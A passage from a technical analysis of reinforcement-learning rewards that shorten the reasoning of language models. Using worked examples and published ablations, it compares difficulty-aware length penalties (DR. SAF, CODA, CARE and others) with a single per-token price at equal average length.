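Chen and colleagues announce a comparison at equal average length but never impose it on the difficulty-aware model. They only describe its easy answers as comparable to those of the static model or much shorter. Equal averages would require

$$p\,\ell_{\text{easy}} + (1-p)\,L_0 = L$$

where $\ell_{\text{easy}}$ is the length of easy answers after training. Since $\ell_{\text{easy}}$ can't go below $\ell_{\min}$, this has a lossless solution only if $L$ is large enough. And the static model loses accuracy only if $L$ is below the threshold for hard problems. The proof therefore works only when

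$$p\,\ell_{\min} + (1-p)\,L_0 \;\le\; L \;<\; \ell_{\max}$$

In the example, the proof covers average lengths from 4,400 up to 6,000 tokens. If only 30% of the problems are easy instead of 60%, the range is empty, because the lowest average possible without shortening the answers to hard problems is 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 8,000 = 6,200 tokens, which is above the threshold of 6,000. With these lengths, more than a third of the problems must be easy for the proof to cover any target.

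Static compression sacrifices no accuracy on hard problems at an average of 7,000 tokens, so the paper's conclusion that it always does needs the upper limit too. At that average, $\ell_{\max} - L$ is negative, and the formula for the loss would even give a gain of 5 points per hard problem.

A milder reward that shortened easy answers to their minimum and hard ones only to their threshold could reach 3,600 tokens without losing accuracy. The lower limit would not apply, because this reward would have some advantage however few easy problems there were. ALP and LASER-D are closer to this than the reward in the proof, since they still favour shorter answers on hard problems, but less strongly or only above a longer target. However, their formulas don't identify the threshold, so they could leave hard answers longer than necessary or make them too short.

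### Easy answers hold few of the tokens

Like the proof, the example assumes that every answer starts at the same length, but real models start with shorter answers on easier problems. Before training, the 7B model in the DR. SAF paper averaged 1,833 tokens on GSM8K and 10,200 on AIME 2024. Assuming equal lengths therefore greatly overstates how many tokens can be saved on easy problems.

*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) provides figures for a more realistic check. It analysed eight answers from R1-Distill-7B to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. The model solved 56.8% of the problems in all eight attempts, close to the 60% in the example.

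How far the easy answers could shrink is a guess, but halving them is plausible. Jayabahu and Adeleke tracked the model's confidence in its answer as it wrote. In answers with a median of about 3,700 tokens, confidence levelled off after a median of about 1,650. So suppose easy answers can fall from 2,342 tokens to 1,200. With 60% easy problems, the share of all tokens that this saves is

$$\frac{0.6 \times (2{,}342 - 1{,}200)}{0.6 \times 2{,}342 + 0.4 \times 7{,}365} = \frac{685}{4{,}351} \approx 16\%$$

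In the example with equal starting lengths, the model could save 45% of its tokens without shortening any hard answers. Here, easy answers contain only 32% of the tokens, so even cutting them to nothing would save no more than that. The true limit is probably lower, because these lengths cover only correct answers, and wrong answers to hard problems are often longer.

Uniform shortening also lowers accuracy less in this version. Cutting every answer by 16% leaves the hard ones at about 6,200 tokens, above the example's threshold of 6,000, so both approaches keep full accuracy. If accuracy on hard problems instead fell by 5 points per 1,000 tokens from the first token cut, the same cut would lower overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. So when the average cut is small enough that hard answers can stay untouched, the advantage of difficulty-aware rewards is between zero and about two points,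 depending on a threshold that nobody has measured for these problems.

Larger reductions leave even less room to treat easy and hard problems differently. If easy answers are at their minimum of 1,200 tokens, halving the overall average to about 2,176 would require cutting hard answers to about 3,640. That would shorten hard answers by 51% and easy ones by 49%, almost the same as a uniform percentage cut. The result depends on the 1,200-token minimum, and easy answers may well be able to go lower. But a model whose answers to easy problems are already fairly short can't halve its average length by shortening only those.

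### Hard problems are not all alike

The proof's hard group includes every problem with a solve rate of 90% or below, from those the model nearly always solves to those it never solves. Shortening the model's answers to the problems it never solves cannot reduce accuracy.

In Jayabahu and Adeleke's data, the model solved 17.4% of the problems in none of its eight attempts and 25.8% in only some of them. If only the second group loses accuracy, shortening every answer to 5,000 tokens in the worked example lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of 2. Answers to the unsolved problems could then also be shortened without losing accuracy, but the reward in the proof leaves them at full length.

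Some partially solvable problems even seem to benefit from shorter answers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B with a static penalty and compared its answers to each MATH problem before and after training. Among problems the model originally solved 25% to 50% of the time, many ended up with shorter and more accurate answers. Training on mathematics may also have improved the model in other ways, so the shortening didn't necessarily cause the gain in accuracy. Still, the result seems to conflict with a proof in which shortening answers to hard problems can never raise accuracy.

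### What a static penalty really shortens

In the proof, the static model loses accuracy because it shortens easy and hard answers by the same amount. He et al. found that a static penalty does shorten answers at every level of difficulty, including on hard problems. But the reductions needn't be equal, because an ideal learner would cut the tokens that contribute least to accuracy, wherever they are.

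In the DR. SAF paper's comparison, a static penalty (Arora and Zanette's rule) shortened the 7B model's answers from 1,833 tokens to 263 on GSM8K, the easy set, and from 10,200 to 7,464 on AIME 2024, the hard one. The GSM8K answers shrank by a larger percentage (86% against 27%), but the AIME answers lost more tokens (2,736 against 1,570), so which set the penalty shortened more depends on the unit. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the proof, which assumes equal starting lengths, so that cutting the same number of tokens also cuts the same percentage.

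Jayabahu and Adeleke trained R1-Distill-7B with a global length penalty and found that, on AMC problems, it shortened the longest answers but left the typical one slightly longer. The mean length of the model's reasoning fell by about 6%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, but the median rose from 4,100 to 4,414. The biggest reductions came from a group of answers, under 7% of the total, in which the model's confidence had already peaked but the final answer was wrong. In these, the average number of tokens written after the peak fell from 6,369 to 2,289.

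Cutting rambling answers loses little accuracy, so static penalties can perform better than the proof implies. But the penalty in this experiment was weak. A stronger one would have to cut other answers too, once it had cut the rambling ones.

### The 90% rule doesn't protect easy problems completely

According to the proof, accuracy on easy problems stays above 90%, which Chen and colleagues treat as approximately equal to $A_{\text{high}}$. This approximation can hide a large loss. If the model starts at 99% on easy problems, its accuracy can fall to 91% before the bonus for brevity stops. If 60% of the problems are easy, that drop lowers overall accuracy by 4.8 points, more than twice the 2-point advantage in the worked example.

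The 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.4% to 88.1% under DR. SAF, which is some sign of this in practice. The rule monitored a different set of problems from the GSM8K test set, so this isn't a direct test of it. A stricter threshold, such as 98%, would limit the loss but need far more rollouts to measure.

The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. But with 12 rollouts per problem, as in DR. SAF, a problem with a true solve rate of 80% would be labeled easy 27% of the time. The regret mechanism can correct such a mistake only when the same problem comes up again, and the new estimate is just as noisy.

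### Training on easy problems changes answers to hard ones

In the proof, hard answers keep their original length because nothing rewards shortening them. But the model uses the same weights for easy and hard problems, so if it learns to skip its second check on easy problems, it might skip it on hard ones too.

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) relied on this kind of spillover in *Shorter but not Worse*. They trained the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 without a length penalty. Many training recipes discard easy problems, but this one removed only those the model solved in all 16 attempts and gave extra weight to the moderately easy ones. After a further stage of training on harder problems, the model matched its original accuracy on AIME 2025 with answers almost half as long.

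The paper attributes the shortening to easy problems, whose short correct answers supply most of the reward. Another possible cause is the 16,000-token limit used in training, which cut off more than 15% of answers at the start. Such a limit directly rewards shorter answers, especially on hard problems. On AIME 2025, accuracy under the same limit rose from about 33% to 70% during the first stage, which suggests that learning to finish within the limit was a large part of the change. The experiment makes spillover from easy problems plausible but doesn't measure how much of the shortening it caused.

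DR. SAF's results also contradict the assumption that answers to hard problems keep their length. The 7B model's average answer on AIME 2024 fell from 10,200 tokens to 6,288. Its accuracy was about 50%, so at most 56% of the problems can have had a solve rate above 90%. For these problems to account for the whole reduction, their answers would have had to shrink by about 7,000 tokens on average. That is hardly possible, because answers to problems a model has mastered are usually well below the average length to begin with. Answers to harder problems must have shrunk too, either through spillover or because ordinary reinforcement learning also tends to shorten this model's answers.

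If spillover removes only unnecessary tokens from hard answers, it helps reach lower average lengths than the proof's reward could. But it also makes a difficulty-aware reward behave more like a static one, and the proof's guarantee for hard problems no longer holds.

### New problems

No solve rate is available for a test problem, so the model has to infer from the problem's text whether a short answer is enough. In one line, the proof assumes that training on short correct answers raises the probability of a short correct answer to a new problem of similar difficulty by some positive amount $\epsilon$. Whether difficulty-aware rewards keep more accuracy in practice depends mostly on whether this assumption holds.

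Jayabahu and Adeleke found that the transfer largely failed. Besides the global penalty, they trained models with a separate length budget for each problem, based on the lengths of its correct answers and the point at which the model could already answer correctly. Within training groups, shorter answers almost always had higher advantages, as intended, and the budgets tightened by 30 to 60%. Yet on AMC problems, the best of these models used 5,996 tokens, only 4.5% fewer than the original model.

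They conclude that the global penalty beat every per-problem budget because it shortened answers slightly more. But the best per-problem budget was more accurate at nearly the same length, scoring 83.0% against 80.3% for the global penalty. They put the variation between training runs at about two points and the sampling error at about four, so the results don't favour either method. The results do show that a model trained with a reward tailored to each problem doesn't necessarily learn to tailor its answers to new ones.

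The required length is hard to judge in advance. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested a method that asks GPT-4o to guess how many tokens a problem needs and then to answer within that number. It was slightly less accurate than telling the model not to use proper grammar, and it used more tokens. Asking for an immediate answer, and requesting reasoning only if a perfect checker rejected it, did work, but a user without an answer key has no such checker. These were prompts for a model without long reasoning, so training may do better, but the gap between the two methods shows how much adjusting length to difficulty depends on an accurate signal of difficulty.

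### A limit on the penalty

*PACE* (2026) makes a different case against using one penalty for all problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, every token costs $\alpha$, and problem $q$ needs at least $L_q^*$ tokens. A wrong answer of almost no length earns about 0. Solving the problem is worthwhile only if it earns more than that, so

$$1 - \alpha L_q^* > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha < \frac{1}{L_q^*}$$

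If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, solving a problem that needs 2,000 tokens is worthwhile only while the penalty stays below 0.5 per thousand tokens. For a problem that needs 6,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.17. According to *PACE*, a fixed penalty must therefore either make the model give up on hard problems or put too little pressure on easy ones. A penalty that rises with the solve rate avoids this, provided that easy problems need fewer tokens.

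The limit is tighter than this for hard problems, because the model may not solve them. At a solve rate of 20%, the penalty limit for the 6,000-token problem is only about 0.03 per thousand tokens. This strengthens the case against large fixed penalties on every token.

But the dilemma doesn't apply to static rewards such as Arora and Zanette's, under which giving up never increases the reward. The claim that a small penalty puts too little pressure on easy problems is also doubtful under GRPO, because GRPO normalizes away the size of the penalty whenever all the rollouts are correct. And the argument in *PACE* is about avoiding collapse, not about how accurate two models are at equal average length.

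### The concavity argument

Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, offer a theoretical argument for DDPO, a method that rewards shorter answers on easy problems and longer ones on hard problems. They start from how accuracy varies with answer length on a single problem. They sampled 200 answers per problem from a 14B model, grouped them by length and found that accuracy typically rose with length, peaked and then fell.

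They model this as a concave function $f(\ell)$, the accuracy of answers with $\ell$ tokens, with its peak at an optimal length $\ell^*$. Concave means that the curve bends downwards, so a straight line between any two of its points never lies above it. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$E[f(\ell)] \;\le\; f(E[\ell]) \;\le\; f(\ell^*)$$

where $E$ is the average over the model's answers. The left-hand step means that answers of varying length are on average no more accurate than answers that all have the mean length. The right-hand step means that no mean length beats the optimum. Xia and colleagues conclude that training should move the average length to $\ell^*$ and make the lengths as similar as possible.

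If the curve is right, accuracy is highest when every answer has exactly $\ell^*$ tokens, but lower variance in length doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 80% at 5,000 tokens and falls by 5 points for every 1,000 tokens in either direction. If half the answers have 4,000 tokens and half have 6,000, average accuracy is 75%. If 90% have 5,000 tokens, 5% have 1,000 and 5% have 9,000, the variance is larger, but average accuracy is higher, at 78%.

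A bigger problem is that $f$ describes answers that happened to have a certain length. Long answers may be wrong because the model got stuck, and in that case making it stop earlier wouldn't make them right. The argument also assumes the curve stays fixed while training changes the lengths, but training changes the model and therefore the curve.

The argument also doesn't establish that a difficulty-aware reward is better at equal average length. It treats each problem separately, with no shared token budget, so it doesn't hold the average fixed. Applied across problems, Jensen's inequality can even favour uniform lengths. Suppose two problems each lose 5 points of accuracy for every 1,000 tokens below 6,000. At an average of 5,000 tokens, giving both problems 5,000 lowers average accuracy by 5 points, while giving one 2,000 and the other 8,000 lowers it by 10. A difficulty-aware reward has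 an advantage only because easy and hard problems have different curves relating accuracy to length, which the DR. SAF proof assumes from the start.

The link between the theory and DDPO's reward is also weak. Xia and colleagues estimate the optimal length as the average length of correct answers to problems with the same solve rate, and measure each answer's length relative to that average. But all the answers in a group have the same reference length, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The reference length can affect training only through two extra rules that switch off the length reward for very short or very long answers. On an easy problem, the length reward therefore favours ever shorter answers, down to a lower limit, rather than answers near $\ell^*$.

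In the ablation without the extra rules, the version with the reference length scored 65.5% with 5,968 tokens, and the version without it scored 65.0% with 5,692. GRPO should treat the two rewards identically, so this difference is probably due to chance variation between training runs.

### Thresholds instead of slopes

Both the proof and the concavity argument assume that accuracy changes gradually with length. Lee and colleagues found a more abrupt change. They tested 31 prompts that asked for shorter reasoning in different ways, from "be concise" to a word limit, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across these prompts, Claude's answers to one MATH500 problem were nearly all correct when they were longer than about 53 tokens and nearly all wrong when they were shorter.

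They call this minimum the problem's token complexity. Across models and datasets, a single length threshold per problem correctly classified about 90 to 97% of the answers as right or wrong. This figure overstates how well a threshold predicts correctness, because they chose each threshold to fit the results, and a problem that a model always or never solves fits perfectly. The models are also old, and their answers are only a few hundred tokens long. Reasoning models often solve a problem in some rollouts and fail in others of similar length, so a strict threshold can't fully explain when they succeed.

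Lee and colleagues prove that if each problem had a strict token threshold, the best way to use a fixed average length would be to give problems exactly the tokens they need, starting with those that need the fewest, until the tokens run out.

Suppose that in the worked example the model solves every easy problem if it uses at least 2,000 tokens and every hard problem if it uses at least 6,000, and otherwise fails. Using 5,000 tokens on every problem solves only the easy ones, for an accuracy of 60%. Using 3,000 on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones solves them all at the same average length. The advantage of the difficulty-aware split is then 40 points instead of 2.

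When the average is 3,000 tokens, however, the best split under the proof's assumptions gives every hard problem 4,500 tokens, which solves none of them and leaves accuracy at 60%. Giving three quarters of the hard problems 6,000 tokens each and the rest none raises accuracy to 90%. So when the budget is tight and the thresholds are strict, the best policy gives some hard problems no tokens, whereas difficulty-aware rewards are designed to give hard problems more.

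## One price per token, and which problems gain from more tokens

With strict thresholds, the best way to use a fixed average length is to give tokens first to the problems that need the fewest. When accuracy rises gradually instead, the best division of tokens depends on the marginal gain, the increase in the chance of a correct answer from one more token. An ideal learner that is penalized equally for every token finds this division without estimating difficulty. Any argument for difficulty-aware rewards therefore has to rest on how real training falls short of that ideal.

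### Equal marginal gains

Let $f_i(n)$ be the chance that the model solves problem $i$ with an answer of $n$ tokens, and let $g_i(n)$ be the slope of that curve, which is the marginal gain. Suppose another thousand tokens would add 4 percentage points on one problem and 1 point on a second. Moving a hundred tokens from the second problem to the first then gains about 0.4 points and loses about 0.1. Trades like this keep paying until the marginal gains are equal. With diminishing returns, each trade also narrows the gap, so the best division satisfies

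$$g_i(n_i) = \lambda \quad \text{for every problem that gets any tokens}$$

where $\lambda$ is the same number for all of them. A problem whose first token adds less than $\lambda$ gets none.

A learner that maximises accuracy minus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per token maximises $f_i(n) - \lambda n$ on each problem, so it keeps writing until the marginal gain falls to $\lambda$. This is the same condition as before. The same reward rule therefore produces different lengths on different problems.

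A stronger result holds even without diminishing returns. Suppose certain lengths maximise total accuracy minus $\lambda$ times total tokens. Any other division of the same number of tokens across the problems incurs the same penalty, so if it were more accurate it would also score higher, which contradicts the assumption. A perfect learner with a single token price $\lambda$ therefore gets the highest accuracy possible at its average length, and no difficulty-aware reward can beat it in an equal-length comparison. Without diminishing returns, though, there may be average lengths that no single price produces.

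### A worked example

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, with accuracy curves

$$f_{\text{easy}}(n) = 0.95\,(1 - e^{-n/500}), \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(n) = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-n/4000})$$

Accuracy on easy problems approaches 95% within a few thousand tokens, while accuracy on hard ones climbs slowly towards 50%. At a price of 0.025 per thousand tokens, setting each slope equal to the price gives

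$$n_{\text{easy}} = 500 \ln\frac{0.0019}{0.000025} \approx 2{,}165, \qquad n_{\text{hard}} = 4000 \ln\frac{0.000125}{0.000025} \approx 6{,}438$$

The average is 4,302 tokens. The table compares this division with two others that have the same average.

| Division | Easy tokens | Hard tokens | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 4,302 | 4,302 | 95.0% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
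| One price | 2,165 | 6,438 | 93.8% | 40.0% | 66.9% |
| Shifted further | 1,274 | 7,330 | 87.6% | 42.0% | 64.8% |

With the same penalty per token on every problem, answers to hard problems are already three times as long as answers to easy ones. Moving about 890 more tokens from each easy problem to each hard one raises accuracy by 2 points on the hard problems but lowers it by 6 on the easy ones, which removes most of the advantage over equal lengths. To get this division, a developer would have to penalize each token about seven times as heavily on easy problems as on hard ones.

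Milder differences in the penalty per token lower accuracy only slightly. If the penalty is proportional to the solve rate, as in ALP, and the learner treats that rate as fixed, the lengths at the same average are about 1,800 and 6,800 tokens. Accuracy is then 66.6%, 0.2 points below the optimum.

Dividing the price per token by seven on hard problems has the same effect on length as multiplying the reward for a correct answer to them by seven. The third division would be best for someone who valued correct answers to hard problems seven times as much. But benchmark accuracy counts every problem equally, and by that measure the third division gives hard problems too large a share of the tokens.

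### The easy and hard problems in the DR. SAF proof

The proof for DR. SAF reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that a static penalty shortens all answers by the same amount. In the proof's worked example, easy answers can shrink to 2,000 tokens without losing accuracy, while hard ones lose accuracy below 6,000.

An ideal learner would stop cutting at exactly those lengths under any single price between zero and 0.05 per thousand tokens, because further cuts would lower accuracy by more than they reduced the penalty. A static penalty can therefore reach an average of 3,600 tokens without losing accuracy, compared with 4,400 for the reward in the proof.

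A single price does have a weakness in this example. Above 0.05 per thousand tokens, shortening the hard answers increases the reward all the way down to the minimum length, so the average length drops straight from 3,600 tokens to 2,000. This happens because the proof assumes that accuracy rises linearly with length, and a curve with diminishing returns would remove the jump.

### From one price to a price for each question

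Wu and colleagues use the marginal condition to motivate CODA. They define the utility of spending $n$ tokens on question $q$ as

$$U_q(n) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid q, n) - \lambda\,C(n)$$

where $C(n)$ is the cost, typically proportional to the number of tokens. The model should write until the marginal gain falls to the marginal cost. They then assume that, at any given length, a harder question gains at least as much from another token as an easier one. With diminishing returns, it follows that harder questions deserve longer answers. Up to this point, one price applies to every question.

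They then replace $\lambda$ with a separate price $\lambda_q$ for each question, arguing that giving harder questions more tokens is equivalent to lowering the price of those tokens. This would be right if the learner were given the same accuracy curve for every question, since only the price could then make the lengths differ. But a learner that responds to the real curves already writes more on hard questions, so lowering the price as well counts difficulty twice. In the worked example, this reduces accuracy from 66.9% to 64.8%.

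The assumption that harder questions gain at least as much from every token can't hold as stated either. Accuracy at $n$ tokens equals accuracy at zero tokens plus all the marginal gains up to $n$, so harder questions would end up at least as accurate as easy ones at every length, unless the model could already answer the easy ones without reasoning. The argument only requires that harder questions gain more near the length where the model stops. In the worked example, easy problems gain more per token up to about 1,555 tokens, and harder ones gain more beyond that. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that their algorithm doesn't depend on the assumption, which is fair, but it also means that the optimality argument doesn't support the algorithm.

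The ablation of $\alpha$, CODA's penalty on easy problems, allows a rough check on how well CODA divides its tokens. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy the 8B model lost per thousand tokens removed, as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.2 (the default) and from 0.2 to 0.4. These figures are calculated from the reported accuracies and lengths.

| Benchmark | Loss per 1,000 tokens, $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2 | Loss per 1,000 tokens, $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 |
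|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 8.2 |
| MATH | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 2.4 |

Up to the default strength, CODA removed tokens with almost no loss of accuracy on any benchmark. Beyond it, accuracy fell more than three times as much per thousand tokens removed on GSM8K as on AIME. So at $\alpha$ = 0.4 the model was probably using too few tokens on easy problems, as in the third row of the worked example. The AIME figures are noisy, and the models compared were trained separately.

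Wu and colleagues also trained the same models with a static penalty, Arora and Zanette's rule with a strength of 0.1. Relative to ordinary GRPO, it shortened the 8B model's answers by 53% on GSM8K and 9% on AIME 2024. The cuts were 56% and 8% for the 14B model, and 44% and 30% for the 4B model. The larger cuts on easy problems aren't a clean test of a uniform per-token penalty, because the rule penalizes each token less on problems where lengths vary more.

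### Do static penalties stop too early?

A different objection to fixed prices comes from Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*. They assume that accuracy rises with length up to some point $L^*$ and is flat after it. With a fixed price, the model stops at the length $L_s$ where

$$\text{Acc}'(L_s) = \lambda$$

The slope is zero at $L^*$, so any positive per-token penalty makes the model stop before reaching it. They conclude that static penalties enforce efficiency too early and reduce accuracy.

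The first part is correct, but it isn't a flaw in the penalty. The last tokens before $L^*$ add less to accuracy than to the penalty, and if average length is limited, they would add more accuracy on some other problem. In the worked example, the model stops at 93.8% on easy problems, although 95% is possible, and at 40% on hard ones, although 50% is possible. This is still the most accurate way to divide tokens between easy and hard problems at that average length.

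As a remedy, Liu, Cao and colleagues propose a penalty per token that changes during training. It starts negative, so that longer answers earn a bonus, then turns positive once accuracy levels off and keeps rising. The final length $L_d$ then satisfies $\text{Acc}'(L_d) = \lambda_T$, where $\lambda_T$ is the penalty at the end of training. This is the same condition as for a static penalty, so if the final penalty equals the static one, the two lengths are the same. They also state that accuracy at $L_d$ is close to the maximum, but this requires a small final penalty, and a small fixed penalty would achieve the same result.

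They then show that the changing price gives at least as much reward as the fixed one. However, they score both lengths at $\lambda_T$, and $L_d$ is by definition the best length at that price. At the static price, the same comparison would favour $L_s$.

Longer answers early in training may help a model discover solutions that it would never find under constant pressure to be brief. One method therefore gives a length bonus early on, but only to wrong answers, and only for tokens that a separate language model rates as significant. On MATH500, R1-Distill-1.5B trained this way scored 82.2% with 894 tokens, against 81.4% with 2,771 for PPO without a length reward. But the method also exempts significant tokens in correct answers from any penalty, so this result doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

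### Why real training may miss the optimum

The ideal learner knows how accuracy depends on length for each problem and can set each length freely. A real model has to infer that relationship from the text of a new problem, and learning to be brief on easy problems can also make it briefer on hard ones.

A real learner also moves in small steps and can get stuck. Suppose a problem needs at least 6,000 tokens, and the model succeeds 80% of the time with that many. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a full attempt has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, while giving up gets about zero, so the ideal learner makes the attempt. But if the model's current answers are all between 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long, they all fail, and the shortest ones get the highest reward. Training then makes the answers even shorter, moving them further from the 6,000 tokens the problem needs.

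Noise is another obstacle. In the worked example, shortening a hard answer from 6,438 tokens by 1,000 reduces the token penalty by 0.025 but lowers the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points, so the cut isn't quite worth making. The penalty is known exactly for each rollout, but the loss of accuracy is hard to detect. With 16 rollouts, the difference in success rate between the eight shorter and the eight longer ones has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. These errors average out over enough groups, but a run of a few hundred steps may end before they do.

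The reward that reaches the model may not penalise every token equally. GRPO's normalisation changes the effective penalty per token from group to group, and a cut-off applies no penalty up to the limit and the full penalty beyond it.

Each of these issues could justify treating some problems differently. For example, if normalisation makes the penalty per token too high on problems the model never solves, a lower penalty there might offset it. But the right correction would then depend on the size of the distortion, and a formula based on the solve rate may not match it. A better learner or a cleaner way of computing advantages might also correct the distortion under a static reward.

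### Where length and accuracy go together

CODA's argument, like the DR. SAF proof, assumes that harder problems benefit more from extra tokens. He et al. examined this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each for every problem in GSM8K and MATH500. Because typical lengths differ between problems, they measured each answer's length in standard deviations from the average length of correct answers to the same problem. They left out problems with fewer than three correct answers, then calculated accuracy within each half-standard-deviation band of length.

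On partially solvable problems, those with solve rates between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of correct answers and fell for shorter and longer ones. On easy problems, accuracy was high at nearly all lengths and dropped slightly for the longest answers. On hard problems, it was low at all lengths. Two small Gemma 4 models and an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed broadly the same pattern, though not equally clearly. He et al. conclude that length control should focus on partially solvable problems.

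Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because accuracy can't vary with length on a problem the model solves every time. Between 72% and 94% of the problems classed as easy are of this kind, depending on the model and dataset. The flat curve doesn't mean that the model would still solve them with a quarter of the tokens. The position of the peak also depends partly on the measure. Zero on the scale is the average length of the correct answers, so if wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones, accuracy will tend to peak near zero whatever causes the errors.

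The length-sensitive group is also small. Subtracting the easy and hard problems from the 500 in MATH500 leaves 36 partially solvable problems for the 1.7B model, 20 for the 4B model and 23 for the 8B model. In GSM8K, it leaves 82, 39 and 25 out of 1,319. If better lengths raised the 4B model's accuracy on those 20 MATH500 problems by 20 points, its overall score would rise by only 0.8 points. Reallocating tokens is therefore unlikely to produce large gains on a benchmark where the model already solves most problems.

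More fundamentally, a correlation between length and accuracy within a model's samples doesn't show how training the model to write more or less would affect its accuracy. The same is true of Xia and colleagues' accuracy curves. To test the effect of training, He and colleagues also compared their static penalty, which subtracts $\ell/6{,}144$ from the reward, with a long reward that adds the same amount.

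The penalty hardly changed accuracy on the hardest and easiest problems. Like the 1.7B model, the larger models gained accuracy on problems with solve rates between 25% and 50%, and for the 4B model the largest gains often came with the largest cuts in length. The long reward lengthened the 4B model's answers by up to 6,500 tokens, but accuracy on partially solvable problems rose in some cases and fell in others. Both sets of models trained on the same problems, so general practice at mathematics can't fully explain why the penalty did better.

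However, the long reward is a poor test of whether more thinking helps. It rewards every token, useful or not, and a wrong answer at the 6,144-token limit gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with no reasoning. During training, answers reached that limit, and the share with a readable final answer fell to about 35% for the 1.7B model and 40% for the 8B model. Later answers also contained more repeated checking. Rewarding length therefore produced padding, so the results don't show what a model would do if it were allowed more tokens but not rewarded for using them.

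### Comparing shorter answers with longer ones

He and colleagues built these findings into a reward called CARE, which doesn't use the solve rate. For each problem, it sorts the group's rollouts by length and compares accuracy in the shorter half with accuracy in the longer half. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} + d\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}, \qquad d = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the shorter half is more accurate} \\ 0 & \text{if the halves are equally accurate} \\ +1 & \text{if the longer half is more accurate} \end{cases}$$

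Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, five of the eight shorter ones are correct and three of the eight longer ones are correct. Then $d$ is −1, and with $L_{\max}$ at 6,144, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of about 0.67 and one of 5,000 tokens gets about 0.19. If the counts were reversed, the same answers would get about 1.33 and 1.81.

CARE estimates whether the marginal gain is above or below zero, without comparing that gain with a price. It therefore targets the most accurate length for each problem, not the best way to divide a limited average length across problems. It also avoids one of GRPO's distortions, because when every rollout is correct or every one is wrong, the halves are equal and the length term disappears, so normalisation can't amplify it. But the reward then puts no direct pressure on the model to shorten answers to problems it always solves, although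 the trained models' answers did become shorter on average.

The sign of $d$ is a noisy estimate, because each half contains only eight answers. If length makes no difference and the model solves the problem half the time, the halves tie in only about 20% of groups. In the other 80%, CARE rewards or penalises length at full strength when it should do neither, though it does each equally often. If shorter answers are correct 55% of the time and longer ones 45%, $d$ has the right sign in about 56% of groups and the wrong one in about 26%.

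He and colleagues tested how stable the signal was by drawing smaller sets of answers from each group of 16 and checking whether $d$ stayed the same. The table shows the range across the three models. The last column covers only groups where the full 16 answers gave a non-zero $d$.

| Answers used | Same $d$ as with all 16 | Same $d$, where it was non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87–91% | 51–52% |
| 8 | 93–95% | 74–75% |
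| 12 | 96–98% | 88–89% |

They conclude that CARE isn't sensitive to group size, but the last column doesn't support this, since nearly half of the non-zero signals changed with four answers. Agreement is much higher in the first column because most groups give zero. The two columns together imply that $d$ was zero in at least 73% of full groups for the 1.7B model and about 80% for the larger ones, so a rule that always returned zero would agree that often too. The smaller sets also share their answers with the full group, which is itself a noisy reference. These figures therefore measure consistency and give little evidence of whether longer answers would have helped.

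### Tight budgets favour easy problems

Studies that divide a fixed amount of compute among problems at inference time, without retraining the model, give more direct evidence on marginal gains. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) sampled 100 reasoning traces per GSM8K problem from R1-Distill-1.5B. Every 16 tokens, up to 256, they inserted a phrase that forced the model to give its answer. The share of correct answers at each point gives an accuracy curve for each problem. Because the experimenters chose the stopping points, these curves show the effect of length better than comparing naturally short and long answers would.

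Their allocator starts every problem with 16 tokens and then repeatedly gives 16 more to whichever problem has the largest predicted gain. When given the true curves, it gave most of a small budget to easy problems. As the budget grew, it added tokens to medium problems and then to hard ones. Difficulty-aware rewards are meant to do the opposite, but the earlier worked example behaves like the allocator if the average length is short enough.

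| Average tokens | One price (easy / hard) | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 1,361 / 0 | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1,555 | 1,555 / 1,555 | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| 4,302 | 2,165 / 6,438 | 66.9% | 64.0% |

When the average budget is below 680 tokens per problem, hard problems get no tokens, because even their first token adds less than another token on an easy problem. They get longer answers than easy ones only when the average exceeds 1,555. Whether hard problems should get more therefore depends on the budget as well as the problems. They may well need more tokens than easy ones in reasoning models trained to write several thousand, but usually not in a model with 256 tokens per problem.

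In practice, the allocator has to predict the gains. Brown and colleagues report that allocating tokens by predicted gain raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points over equal budgets. An allocator based on predicted curves beat equal budgets at averages up to about 96 tokens, but fell behind somewhere between 96 and 128 because its errors outweighed the benefit. Simply sorting problems into easy, medium and hard worked better, although the classifier was right only 66.3% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "medium".

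Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, look at accuracy curves without diminishing returns at the start. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that accuracy stays near zero up to some length, then rises quickly and finally levels off or declines. Their method, CLEAR, models the utility of $t$ tokens on problem $i$ as zero up to a threshold $\tau_i$, and beyond it as

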